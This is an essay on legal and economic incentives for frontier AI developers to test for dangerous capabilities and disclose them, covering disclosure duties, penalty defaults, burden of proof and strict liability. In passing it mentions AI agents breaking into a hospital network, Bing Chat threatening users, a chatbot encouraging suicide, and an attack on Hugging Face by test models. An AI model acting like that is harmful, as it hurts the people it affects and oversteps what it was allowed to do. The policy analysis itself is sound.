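If the developer may hide bad news, it expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 from testing. If it must disclose whatever it finds, it expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 − 2 = −4. Not testing gives 0, so a developer with a duty to disclose won't test. The public still doesn't get the bad news, and it no longer gets the good news either. A penalty of 5 for not testing would lead the developer to test again, because it would rather lose 4 than 5.

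The example leaves out that the developer can use what it learns. Suppose discovering the danger lets the developer prevent an accident that would have cost it 25 in damages. A bad result then costs the developer a net 5, and testing under the disclosure duty yields 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 − 2 = 1. The developer therefore tests even without a penalty. Liability for accidents can thus encourage testing if the developer expects to pay for them. It discourages testing when the results would do more to help claimants win than to help the developer prevent harm.

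Defendants may avoid information even when it is free. *Ignorance Is Bliss?* (Ayouni, Friehe and Gabuthy, 2026) models defendants who can learn how much they were at fault, and who would make better decisions in the lawsuit if they knew. Some still prefer not to know, because the answer might damage their view of themselves. It is uncertain how far this applies to a company, but the people who choose its tests may not want to learn that their own model is dangerous.

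### When outsiders distrust silence

Most importantly, the example leaves out how outsiders react to silence. Suppose they distrust any developer that publishes nothing, which lowers its payoff by s whether it hid a bad result or never tested. If the developer may hide bad news, testing yields 0.8 × 5 − 0.2s − 2, or 2 − 0.2s. Not testing yields −s, so testing is better by 2 + 0.8s. If s is 5, the advantage of testing rises from 2 to 6, because a developer that gets a good result can publish it and avoid distrust.

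If the test is so cheap and well known that everyone assumes the developer has run it, unraveling returns, and hiding a bad result hurts the developer about as much as disclosing it. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite found in 1985 that if no law requires disclosure, a seller that can test its product for free will test it and reveal the result. A law that requires disclosure may lead the same seller not to test. If the law deters sellers from hiding bad results, customers can believe that a silent seller doesn't know of any, and s falls back toward 0.

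Steven Shavell's 1994 model of information gathered before a sale was more favorable to disclosure duties. Shavell confirmed that sellers gather more information when they may keep it to themselves, but found that they gather too much, because a seller can profit from good news even if it doesn't help anyone use the product better. He concluded that sellers should have to disclose.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that either answer is possible. In their model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause, but outsiders can't see how much this would cost the company. Some companies don't investigate because it is too expensive. As in Dye's model, a company with a bad result can therefore pass for one that has no result.

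A disclosure duty reduces the number of companies that test, because they can no longer hide bad results and because customers stop penalizing those that don't test. Too few companies will probably test under the duty, because a company captures only part of the social value of the information. It captures half if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Without the duty, more companies test, but customers never hear the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which system is better.

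However, their case for voluntary disclosure depends on the additional tests showing that some products are safer than customers thought, which leads people to buy products they would otherwise have wrongly avoided. With AI, outsiders most need to know about dangerous capabilities, and voluntary disclosure leaves those results hidden. A better argument for letting developers keep results private is that a developer that discovers a danger may quietly fix it. The model excludes this possibility because companies choose their precautions before they learn about the harm.

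The model also assumes that the state has some chance of finding out whether a company holds information. Polinsky and Shavell defend this assumption by pointing to subpoenas and testimony under oath. If California's account of OpenAI's replies to its subpoenas is accurate, those powers may work slowly against a frontier developer.

### How negligence and strict liability distort testing

Polinsky and Shavell also model liability for harm. Under negligence, companies take reasonable care and so never owe damages. Customers still bear the harm, so the results are the same as without liability. Under strict liability, companies compensate customers in full, so customers have no reason to care how risky a product is and companies gain nothing by hiding the risk from them. Companies still have a reason to investigate, because they must set a price that covers the damages they will owe.

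Strict liability therefore seems to be a solution, but only if victims can win their cases. If only the company's own tests could prove that its product caused the harm, the company can still protect itself by not testing. Wagner had already criticized an earlier paper by Shavell for assuming that claimants could get the necessary evidence elsewhere. Victims also can't be fully compensated if the damages exceed what the company can pay.

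Liability can lead to too much investigation as well. Friehe and Schulte's *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability* studies a company that needs a regulator's approval to sell its product. The company may investigate too little if it isn't liable for all of the harm, but it may also investigate too much, even under full liability. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* finds both tendencies under strict liability for harm that nobody could have discovered before the first injuries. The seller has a reason to test secretly, and more than is socially worthwhile, so that it can withdraw or fix a harmful product before the public notices. It also has a reason to test less, because a whistleblower might leak a bad result. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers may therefore discourage some testing, though without it the public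 would learn less about the tests that developers do run.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover them. He still defends negligence as the best main basis for AI liability.

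Negligence and strict liability give developers reasons to avoid learning different things. Suppose a company plans to release a model's weights for anyone to download. Under negligence, a court asks whether the release was reasonable given what the company knew or should have known. A test showing that a user could remove the safeguards with a few hours of extra training would make the release hard to defend, so the company may prefer not to run it. Avoiding the test is still risky, because a court can decide that the company should have known the result and treat the failure to test as careless. But the claimant may then need to show what a reasonable test would have found. Negligence also gives the company some reason to produce evidence of its care, such as a record of thorough testing that found nothing alarming.

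Under strict liability, neither the damaging test nor the record of care would matter in this way, but the company could still argue that its model didn't cause the harm. If an attacker downloaded the weights and ran the model on a private computer, the company would have no log of the conversation. Proof that the model contributed might have to come from a study of how much it helps attackers, or from a hidden marker in its output that identifies the source. Strict liability therefore gives the company a reason not to run the study or add the marker. If the company offered the model only through its own servers, it would have the same reason to keep fewer logs.

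Ramakrishnan proposes one change that would make missing evidence less useful to a developer. If a model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could bring the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. But he doubts that courts or legislatures can adequately solve the problem by changing liability rules, and wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly. His doubt may be too pessimistic, since even a simple penalty for not testing solves the problem in the numerical example, though it works there because the example has only one kind of test and everyone can see whether the developer ran it.

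### Required records

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more optimistic about legal scrutiny. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that companies will behave better if they must document dangers in records that courts can obtain, a mechanism they call the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". When documentation is optional, a company can protect itself by writing less down. Making it compulsory gives the company a reason to deal with dangers, because a record of a danger it knew about and ignored could be very damaging in court.

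Casper and colleagues describe what one company did without such a duty. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. The case shows that a company may keep useful lessons to itself, but it doesn't show that compulsory records would have made Microsoft more careful. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also argues that mandatory reporting of safety evaluations could discourage developers from rushing and would push the less cautious ones to invest more in safety. Neither paper measures such an effect.

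The two predictions are compatible because Ramakrishnan is concerned with evidence that a developer can choose not to create, and Casper and colleagues with records that it must create. The effect of the law depends on how precisely it describes the required record. If the law requires a record only of known dangers, the developer still benefits from not knowing. Requiring the results of a particular test forces the developer to run that test, although it may run it badly.

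### When nobody can tell a good test from a bad one

Suppose the developer in the example can also choose a weak test. It costs 0.5 instead of 2 but misses nine out of ten dangers, so it produces bad news only 2% of the time. If outsiders can't distinguish it from the thorough test, good news is still worth 5.

| Rule | Thorough test | Weak test | No test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer may hide bad news | +2 | +4.4 | 0 |
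| It must disclose all results | −4 | +3.8 | 0 |
| It must also pay 5 if it doesn't test | −4 | +3.8 | −5 |
| It must also pay 40 if a court finds its test too weak, and courts catch 25% of weak tests | −4 | −6.2 | −5 |
| The same, with a penalty of 60, but courts also wrongly condemn 10% of thorough tests | −10 | −11.2 | −5 |

The weak test is more profitable than the thorough one even without a disclosure duty, but the duty widens the difference from 2.4 to 7.8. A penalty for not testing doesn't change this, because the developer complies with the law by running the weak test and publishing the reassuring result. This is easy in frontier AI, where scores depend heavily on the evaluators' effort.

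A penalty for weak tests can work if courts judge tests accurately. If courts catch a quarter of weak tests and never penalize a thorough one, any penalty above about 31 makes thorough testing the developer's best choice. But if they also wrongly penalize one thorough test in ten, the penalty must exceed 52 to make thorough testing better than weak testing. At that level, a developer expects to lose more than 9 by testing thoroughly, so it would rather skip testing and pay the penalty of 5. To prevent this, the legislature would have to raise the penalty for not testing too.

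Pierce thinks that courts would make this mistake often. Judges and juries would have to decide how much testing is enough, and the cost would vary enormously with their answer. A quick test on *Salmonella* bacteria cost less than $10,000, while Pierce puts the average cost of the tests required for a new drug at $231 million. The higher figure includes basic research and failed drugs, so it may overstate the cost. If courts demanded drug-level testing for every unregulated and untested synthetic chemical in commerce, the tests would cost almost $9 trillion, about a year of American economic output at the time. The maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, met the Food and Drug Administration's testing requirements and then paid for extensive further studies. Juries still found it liable for birth defects, although the studies produced no credible evidence that the drug caused them.

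Wagner shares some of this doubt about courts and wants expert agencies to write two lists of required tests. One would set a minimum, perhaps just the *Salmonella* test, and the other would describe the full set that earns immunity. Pierce calls the lists a promising start but sees a problem for a company that has met the minimum without completing the full set. If its cheap test gives a worrying result and it stops testing, a jury may be furious. The company may therefore face an open-ended duty to keep testing. A frontier AI developer would be in the same position after an alarming score on a short screening test.

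Lists also make developers concentrate on whatever is listed. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. An AI regulator could specify the number of attempts, the tools available to the model, and whether its safeguards are switched off. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but the list would need frequent updates, and it couldn't easily specify how much skill or imagination evaluators should use.

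The government could do more of the investigating itself. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) shows that this is sometimes efficient, because a company that investigates harm early has fewer resources left for innovation. But the regulators in the paper typically assess products only after release, which may be too late for an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

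It might be more practical for the developer to run the tests and for outsiders to repeat a sample of them before release. If the outsiders got much higher scores for dangerous capabilities, that would be good evidence that the original test was weak. Suppose these checks caught 80% of weak tests and wrongly flagged only 2% of thorough ones. In the example, a penalty of 11 for weak testing, together with the original 5 for not testing, would then be enough to make the developer test thoroughly.

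## Penalties for failing to investigate or disclose

Only a regulator or an evaluator with early access to a model can repeat the developer's tests before release. Without one, a legislature can make developers pay more for harm their models cause if they knew of the danger and did not disclose it. The theory behind such penalties comes from contract law.

### The miller and the carrier

A default rule fills a gap in a contract, usually with a term that most people in the parties' position would have chosen. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that some default rules, called penalty defaults, instead set a term that the better-informed party doesn't want, so that party has to reveal what it knows to get a different one.

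Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier was late delivering a crankshaft that a mill needed to run, and the miller sued for his lost profits. The court held that he couldn't recover them unless the carrier had known of the special circumstances that made the delay so expensive.

Suppose a carrier has 100 customers. Ten are millers, who each lose £1,000 if a delivery is late, and the other 90 each lose £10. A slow cart is late 5% of the time, while a fast cart is never late but costs £20 more. The fast cart is worth hiring for a miller, who would otherwise lose £50 on average, but not for the other customers, who would lose only £0.50.

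If the carrier had to pay every loss in full and couldn't tell its customers apart, it would send everything by slow cart and add the average loss, £5.45, to every price. A miller who explained his situation would pay £20 extra instead of £5.45, so he would keep quiet. Under the court's rule, a miller who keeps quiet can recover only the ordinary £10, so he does better by explaining his situation and paying for the fast cart.

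Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, denied that such rules exist. *Hadley* doesn't settle the matter, because nine out of ten customers in the example want the rule the court chose. The rule may be an ordinary default that happens to disadvantage millers.

A better candidate is the rule that courts won't enforce a contract missing an essential term, such as the quantity of goods. Hardly anyone signs a contract hoping it will be unenforceable. Schwartz and Scott (2016) call the rule "information-forcing", although they are skeptical of most attempts to write default rules for business contracts. One could still object that refusing to enforce a contract is different from filling a gap in it.

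Ayres (2006) replied in *Ya-Huh* that penalty defaults exist and should exist. In an earlier exchange, Ayres told Posner that modern scholars weren't trying to predict existing law. This earlier answer is more useful here, because a legislature can create a penalty default even if no judge has.

Criticisms of how well penalty defaults work are more relevant. Eric Maskin contributed one to the same symposium, in *Florida State University Law Review*, Volume 33, Number 3, where Ayres reads him as claiming that penalty defaults are inefficient. In the example, the court's rule could be inefficient if 90 of the 100 customers were millers, because almost everyone would have to explain themselves.

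Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, pointed out that the standard theory treats the losses as certain. When losses are uncertain, an informed party may still have a reason to conceal what it knows. A developer is usually in this position, since an alarming test result doesn't mean anyone will misuse the model.

*Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) found another weakness in the rule that courts read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. Insurers have little incentive to write more clearly if the rule affects all their competitors equally and policyholders bear the cost. Frontier developers might likewise stay silent and accept the penalty if their rivals did the same and they could pass the cost on to customers.

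### From contracts to regulation

*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) applies the idea to public law. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh rule that a company can escape by offering the regulator an acceptable alternative. To get the alternative approved, the company has to reveal what it knows, and it may also have to produce information that nobody has yet. Producing new information is especially valuable if companies would otherwise avoid testing.

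The harsh rule has to be a real threat. The Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from harming listed animals, including by damaging their habitat. Since 1982, landowners have been able to get an exemption by submitting a conservation plan, but for years few did. Plans were expensive, approval was uncertain, and the government seldom caught violators. In the 1990s, Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt used the listing of a songbird, the California gnatcatcher, to threaten development across much of southern California. Landowners and local governments then began to negotiate. By September 2001, the government had agreed to more than 360 plans nationally, covering 30 million acres.

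Federal agencies must write a long environmental impact statement for any project that would significantly affect the environment. They often avoid this by adding measures that bring the expected damage below "significant". Karkkainen thinks this can help the environment, but it also means the agency never carries out the full study. An AI developer could similarly add a safeguard that brings its estimated risk just below a reporting threshold, without learning much about what the model can do.

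### Proposition 65

Karkkainen's clearest example of a penalty default is Proposition 65, which California's voters approved in 1986. A business must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before exposing anyone to a chemical on the state's list of carcinogens and reproductive toxins, unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For carcinogens, regulations define that as no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. A violation can cost $2,500 a day, and members of the public can sue to enforce the law even if nobody has fallen ill.

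The exception is hard to use. In one case, the claimants sued dentists for failing to warn patients that their fillings contained mercury. They offered no evidence that the fillings were harmful, but a California appeals court held that the dentists had to prove the fillings posed no significant risk. A business that gives a warning may still face a lawsuit over whether the warning reached the right people.

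A state agency can remove much of this uncertainty by setting a numerical exposure level that counts as safe. Businesses therefore have a reason to give the agency toxicity data and help it set these levels, whereas under ordinary chemical regulation they benefit if the data don't exist. Karkkainen reports that California set nearly 300 such levels, faster and more cheaply than conventional regulators do. This is some of the best evidence that a penalty default can produce new information as well as reveal what companies already know.

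Proposition 65 also led manufacturers to take lead out of faucets, ceramics, crystal glassware and the foil caps on wine bottles to avoid printing a warning. The evidence that it reduced pollution is weaker. David Roe, who helped write the law, credits it with an 85% fall in California's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. But other regulations, and a federal program that published companies' toxic emissions, could explain part of the difference.

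The law also produced warnings almost everywhere, including where they were useless. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge agreed that coffee needed a cancer warning because it contains acrylamide. The state agency later reversed this, citing more than 1,000 studies that had found no significant link, according to a critical article in the Orange County Register. The Cato Institute, which favors less regulation, has argued for years that the law produces too much questionable information. One of its critiques quotes the California Attorney General's office, which tells consumers that a warning is not a regulatory decision that a product is "safe" or "unsafe". A shopper who reads a warning can't tell whether the risk is serious or the business was just being careful.

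Businesses warn so often because a sign costs very little, while a year of violations could cost $912,500 and a risk assessment may be expensive and open to challenge. Campaigns for similar laws failed in Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas.

A penalty for AI developers could lead to useful disclosure or only to generic warnings. If developers could avoid the penalty with a general notice that "this model may assist cyberattacks", they would all publish one. Proposition 65 worked better where manufacturers expected a warning to reduce their sales, or where they could get a clear standard by supplying data.

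### Ramakrishnan's options for legislatures

Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that legislatures could add to AI liability. All of them apply only after a developer has wrongfully caused harm.

One proposal would make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay supracompensatory damages (damages above the victim's loss) if it had failed to discover the harmful incident and disclose it to the public or the government. A milder version would exempt developers that had taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose such incidents from these extra damages. The extra money could go to the victim or to the government. Paying victims would encourage them to sue, which would reveal more hidden evidence, but a few of them might receive very large windfalls.

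This penalty applies to hiding incidents that have already happened. A developer would owe it for concealing that its agents had broken into a hospital's network, but apparently not for concealing an earlier test showing that they could. A legislature that wanted developers to disclose evidence of dangerous capabilities would have to extend the penalty to cover such test results.

Under Ramakrishnan's proposal on outside evaluators, a developer would owe extra damages if it hadn't employed competent, credibly independent third parties to investigate the relevant kind of risk periodically. A court could easily check whether the developer had hired evaluators, but their independence would be harder to judge. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier developers founded and largely staff many of the leading evaluation organizations, and that many of these people probably still own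 shares in those developers. The organizations also rely on developers to give them access to models voluntarily.

If a developer caused certain catastrophic harms without having used such evaluators, its officers and directors would personally have to compensate the victims. Targeting them is sensible because they decide whether to commission a test. The rule would work only if the company couldn't insure or reimburse them.

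Developers and their executives could also be liable for skipping a concrete safety precaution that at least one comparable developer used, if the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe. If tests count as precautions, every developer would have a reason to match the most thorough testing in the industry. But developers would also have a reason to discourage one another from adopting new tests, since under this rule they could be liable for skipping a test only if another developer used it.

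Ramakrishnan thinks these measures deserve consideration but doubts they would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, but he now writes that such capabilities are emerging.

### How large the penalty must be

A simple calculation supports much of his doubt. Let C be what disclosure costs a developer, including lost sales and extra lawsuits, minus anything it saves by preventing accidents. If the developer stays silent, harm follows with probability p, and the hidden evidence then comes out with probability d. The developer therefore pays an extra sanction, S, with probability p × d. Disclosure is the cheaper choice only if

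p × d × S ≥ C, or S ≥ C ÷ (p × d).

If disclosure costs $50 million, the chance of harm is 1%, and the evidence would come out half the time, the penalty S must be at least $50 million ÷ 0.005, or $10 billion. The developer would owe this in addition to ordinary damages.

Even a 50% chance that the evidence comes out is fairly optimistic. The victim has to connect the harm to the model, get far enough in a lawsuit to see the developer's files, and find the right document in them. If each step succeeds half the time, d is 12.5% and the necessary sanction is $40 billion.

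| What the developer hides | Cost of disclosure | Chance of harm | Chance that the evidence then comes out | Minimum sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An incident that has already hurt someone | $50 million | 100% | 50% | $100 million |
| A dangerous capability | $50 million | 1% | 50% | $10 billion |
| The same capability, with evidence that is harder to find | $50 million | 1% | 12.5% | $40 billion |
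| A capability that rarely leads to harm | $50 million | 0.01% | 50% | $1 trillion |
| A dangerous capability that the developer can report confidentially | $5 million | 1% | 50% | $1 billion |

Extra damages are much more practical for hidden incidents than for hidden capabilities, because the harm has already happened and p is 100%. They may still need to be large, since a developer that admits to an incident invites a lawsuit. Suppose an incident caused a loss of $200 million, which the developer will certainly have to pay if it discloses the incident. If hiding it would carry a 10% chance of being caught, disclosure is cheaper only if the extra damages exceed $1.8 billion. That is nine times the loss, about the most that the Supreme Court usually allows in punitive damages. It is less clear how strictly courts would limit extra damages that a legislature had authorized.

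For hidden capabilities, a legislature could set the sanction as a multiple of the harm without having to estimate C or p. Suppose publishing a result would halve the chance of a disaster causing a loss of H. Society gains from publication if 0.5 × p × H is greater than C. If d is also 50%, the developer will publish whenever 0.5 × p × S is at least C, so setting S equal to H gives it the right incentive. If d is only 5%, S must be ten times H.

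This could work for moderately large losses. But the laws on frontier AI are mainly about catastrophes, and the worst of these could cost far more than a developer owns. The formula sets the largest sanctions for the rarest harms. When a rare harm is also enormous, ordinary damages may already take everything the developer could pay, and threatening ten times as much would then add no deterrence.

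Personal liability has the same problem on a smaller scale. If an executive would lose a $500,000 bonus by disclosing a result, and p and d are again 1% and 50%, the personal sanction must be at least $100 million. Some executives could pay that, but many couldn't. The executive may also have left the company before anything goes wrong.

Raising d or lowering C is therefore usually better than continuing to raise S. Whistleblower protections, rules against deleting test records, and outside evaluators who keep their own copies all make hidden evidence more likely to be discovered. If d rises from 10% to 50%, the necessary sanction falls from $50 billion to $10 billion. Confidential reporting lowers C, as does immunity for developers that disclose. A fine that doesn't depend on harm removes p from the calculation.

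### Dangers the developer never looked for

Penalizing developers only for hiding known results would make the testing problem worse. In the earlier example, the developer could run a thorough test, a cheap one that missed nine dangers out of ten, or none, and the model had a 20% chance of being dangerous. With the same costs and payoffs, suppose that a dangerous model causes harm 1% of the time and that the victim can then prove the case half the time. The table compares two ways of applying a $9 billion sanction.

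| What the developer does | Expected result if it pays only for hiding a known danger | Expected result if it pays for any danger it didn't find and disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests thoroughly and discloses | −$4 million | −$4 million |
| Tests thoroughly and hides bad news | −$7 million | −$7 million |
| Tests weakly and discloses | +$3.8 million | −$4.3 million |
| Doesn't test | $0 | −$9 million |

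A developer will run the weak test if the sanction applies only to known dangers, but thorough testing becomes its best choice if the sanction also covers dangers it failed to find. Courts then only have to decide whether the developer disclosed the danger that caused the harm, and not whether its testing was good enough, which they might judge badly. This is an important advantage of the stricter version of Ramakrishnan's first proposal, if a legislature extends it from incidents to capabilities.

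The drawback is that a developer could owe billions for a danger that no test available at the time would have revealed. The milder version avoids this by making liability depend on whether the developer took reasonable measures, but then courts have to judge the quality of tests again.

### Too much disclosure

High penalties can also make important evidence harder to find by encouraging developers to disclose too much. If the sanction is $10 billion and there is a 50% chance that the evidence comes out, a developer that stays silent expects to lose $5 billion times the chance of harm. If adding a result to a report costs $10,000, the developer should add every result with more than a one-in-500,000 chance of leading to harm. It may publish thousands of pages in which one alarming result is easy to miss. Grossman worried about this in ordinary sales, and Proposition 65 shows that it can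 happen.

A larger penalty for failing to disclose doesn't reduce unnecessary warnings, because it gives developers reason to report even less likely dangers. Penalizing unnecessary warnings might reduce their number, but it would also make developers hesitate to disclose results that are hard to interpret.

The law can instead specify what the developer must disclose about each required test, with the most serious findings first. A vague notice would then not protect the developer from liability. Requiring disclosure only for scores above a certain level would keep the reports shorter, but it would give developers a reason to stop testing just before a model reached that level.

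## Shifting the burden of proof to the developer

Extra damages for hiding a danger have no effect until a victim wins a lawsuit, and the evidence needed to win is mostly in the developer's files. Courts and legislatures can reduce what the victim has to prove, so that the developer must produce its own evidence to avoid liability. How much it produces depends on which part of the burden of proof shifts to it.

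### What each rule makes a developer reveal

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and encrypts its records. The hospital can show whose model the agent ran on, but it knows nothing about how the developer tested that model. If the hospital finds no evidence that the developer was careless, a judge would ordinarily end the case before trial.

A permissive inference lets the jury conclude from the break-in alone that the developer was careless. The jury doesn't have to draw that conclusion, so the developer could offer no evidence and might still win. Most developers would probably offer some evidence, but the inference wouldn't require them to disclose any particular evidence.

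If the law shifts the burden of production, the developer must offer some evidence that it took care, or the judge will decide the point in the hospital's favor. A little evidence is usually enough. One engineer's testimony about the tests might suffice, and the hospital would then still have to convince the jury.

If the burden of persuasion shifts, the developer has to convince the jury that it took reasonable care. Relying on one engineer would be risky, so the developer would want to show its test results, the safeguards it considered and its reasons for releasing the model.

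All of these rules also help a complaint survive a motion to dismiss, because the hospital can describe the accident without having to describe the developer's mistakes. The hospital can then use discovery to obtain documents the developer would never volunteer, which may reveal more evidence of dangerous capabilities than the shifted burden itself.

### Res ipsa loquitur

Courts have long let juries infer carelessness from certain accidents, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. Barrels seldom fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless, so the man didn't have to show what the workers had done wrong.

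In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with shoulder pain that developed into paralysis. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't tell which of the doctors and nurses had injured him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the equipment could be required to explain what they had done. But at the retrial, the staff testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge held them liable anyway, so the patient won without learning what had happened.

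Accidents involving AI agents can also have several possible culprits. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be to blame for a rogue agent. A court could follow *Ybarra* and demand an explanation from both, but each might blame the other.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) concerned causation. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign warning that there wasn't one, and it had done neither. Nobody saw the drownings, so the family couldn't prove that a lifeguard would have prevented them. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation hadn't caused the deaths, because a lifeguard could also have testified about what happened, and the motel's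 failure to provide one had deprived the family of that evidence.

Monitoring a model's conversations is like employing a lifeguard because it can stop an attack and leaves a record of one. If a developer was careless not to monitor, a court could make the developer prove that monitoring wouldn't have stopped the attack. The argument would be weaker than in *Haft*, because the motel there had broken a specific safety law, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to log conversations. Different presumptions apply when a developer has evidence and withholds or destroys it.

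### The cheapest place for the burden

In 1997, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier proposed that courts place the burden of proof where the expected spending on proof is lowest. The rule follows from a model in which both sides know the truth and can prove it at some cost, but the court doesn't know it. A party in the model spends money on proof only if it bears the burden and has the truth on its side.

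Let p be the chance that the developer was careless. If the hospital bears the burden of proof, the expected cost is p times what the hospital would spend to prove carelessness. If the developer bears it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times what the developer would spend to prove care.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer was careless, and proof would cost the hospital $3 million or the developer $400,000. The average cost of the burden is then $600,000 if it falls on the hospital (20% of $3 million) and $320,000 if it falls on the developer (80% of $400,000), so the developer should bear it. If discovery cut the hospital's cost of proof to $1 million, its average cost would fall to $200,000, and the burden should stay with the hospital, as it normally does. But some accidents are strong evidence of carelessness. If the agent's behavior raises the chance that the developer was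 careless to 60%, the averages become $600,000 for the hospital and $160,000 for the developer, and the burden should shift to the developer even with discovery.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer saves money on litigation but doesn't necessarily bring out evidence of danger. In the litigation model, a careful developer that bears the burden discloses its evidence, while a careless one discloses nothing and pays damages. The public learns that the silent developer was careless but not what it knew. The model also assumes that the evidence exists and is conclusive, which is optimistic for AI because a jury may not be able to tell a thorough test from a weak one.

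### A malfunction doctrine for AI

Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for models that act like criminals is one version of a broader malfunction doctrine that would let a victim reach the jury by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. Courts could also, or instead, treat behavior as a malfunction if it violates a clear safety expectation of the user or of third parties. A chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide would meet either test.

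The traditional test for *res ipsa loquitur*, whether the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury, does little to separate careless developers from careful ones. Ramakrishnan instead argues that an extreme malfunction suggests the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk of the behavior or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. This inference is weaker for very rare failures, because a model that misbehaves once in a hundred million conversations may have passed every reasonable test.

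His main proposal is a permissive inference, though he also discusses shifting the burden of persuasion. Victims could get their case to a jury without an expert witness. This would help them considerably, because few people outside the industry understand frontier models well enough to testify, and many of those who do aren't independent of it.

The July attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a malfunction, since a person who broke into the company's systems would have committed a crime. The doctrine belongs to negligence law, so it could apply even though OpenAI was only testing the models. Product liability, by contrast, generally covers only products that a company sells or distributes.

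Negligence law mostly doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses, so the victim of an AI agent's fraud might have no claim even if the developer's carelessness were easy to prove. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap with a new duty to take care not to release agents that commit such wrongs.

### Removing proof of fault

Under strict liability, neither side has to prove anything about the developer's care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, defends this rule for advanced AI. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that a model may do something current science can't predict or prevent, and that a victim who sues for negligence would then lose because the developer skipped no reasonable precaution. Stanciuc reports that Weil also warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable under current law.

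Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Courts have held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it had released a model whose dangerous behavior it couldn't prevent would invite punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defense against a claim over its model's dangerous behavior. Instead, developers argue that they took reasonable precautions. Their choice of defense supports his argument, although the early lawsuits mostly concern chatbots and suicide, where a developer could hardly claim it didn't foresee the danger.

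The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that strict liability is needed for a practical reason: victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only a few laboratories have the information about design, training and safety choices.

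The Future of Life Institute's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would be liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, and couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A single hospital whose records had been encrypted would probably have to argue that its case met the infrastructure condition.

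Two of the bill's provisions would keep a developer's test results relevant. The bill covers only models capable of causing catastrophic harm, so a developer might use reassuring evaluations to argue that its model wasn't covered. And if a developer releases a model's weights, it would be liable for five years for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes involving the model or its derivatives. Test results would be some of the best evidence of what the developer could have foreseen.

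### Strict liability and bankruptcy

Ramakrishnan's main economic objection to strict liability concerns harms larger than a developer can pay for. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe and chooses among three safety programs that would reduce that chance. The table shows each program's cost plus the developer's expected payments. The last column assumes a court would excuse a developer that had adopted at least the advanced program.

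| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

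Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic program, because it can't lose more than $5 billion and extra safety mostly protects other people's money. Under negligence it chooses the advanced program, which frees it from liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the comprehensive program, but on these numbers the incentive is too small, because the program costs $200 million and a developer that did nothing would expect to lose only $100 million. Society would gain from the comprehensive program, since it reduces the expected damage from $4 billion to $200 million.

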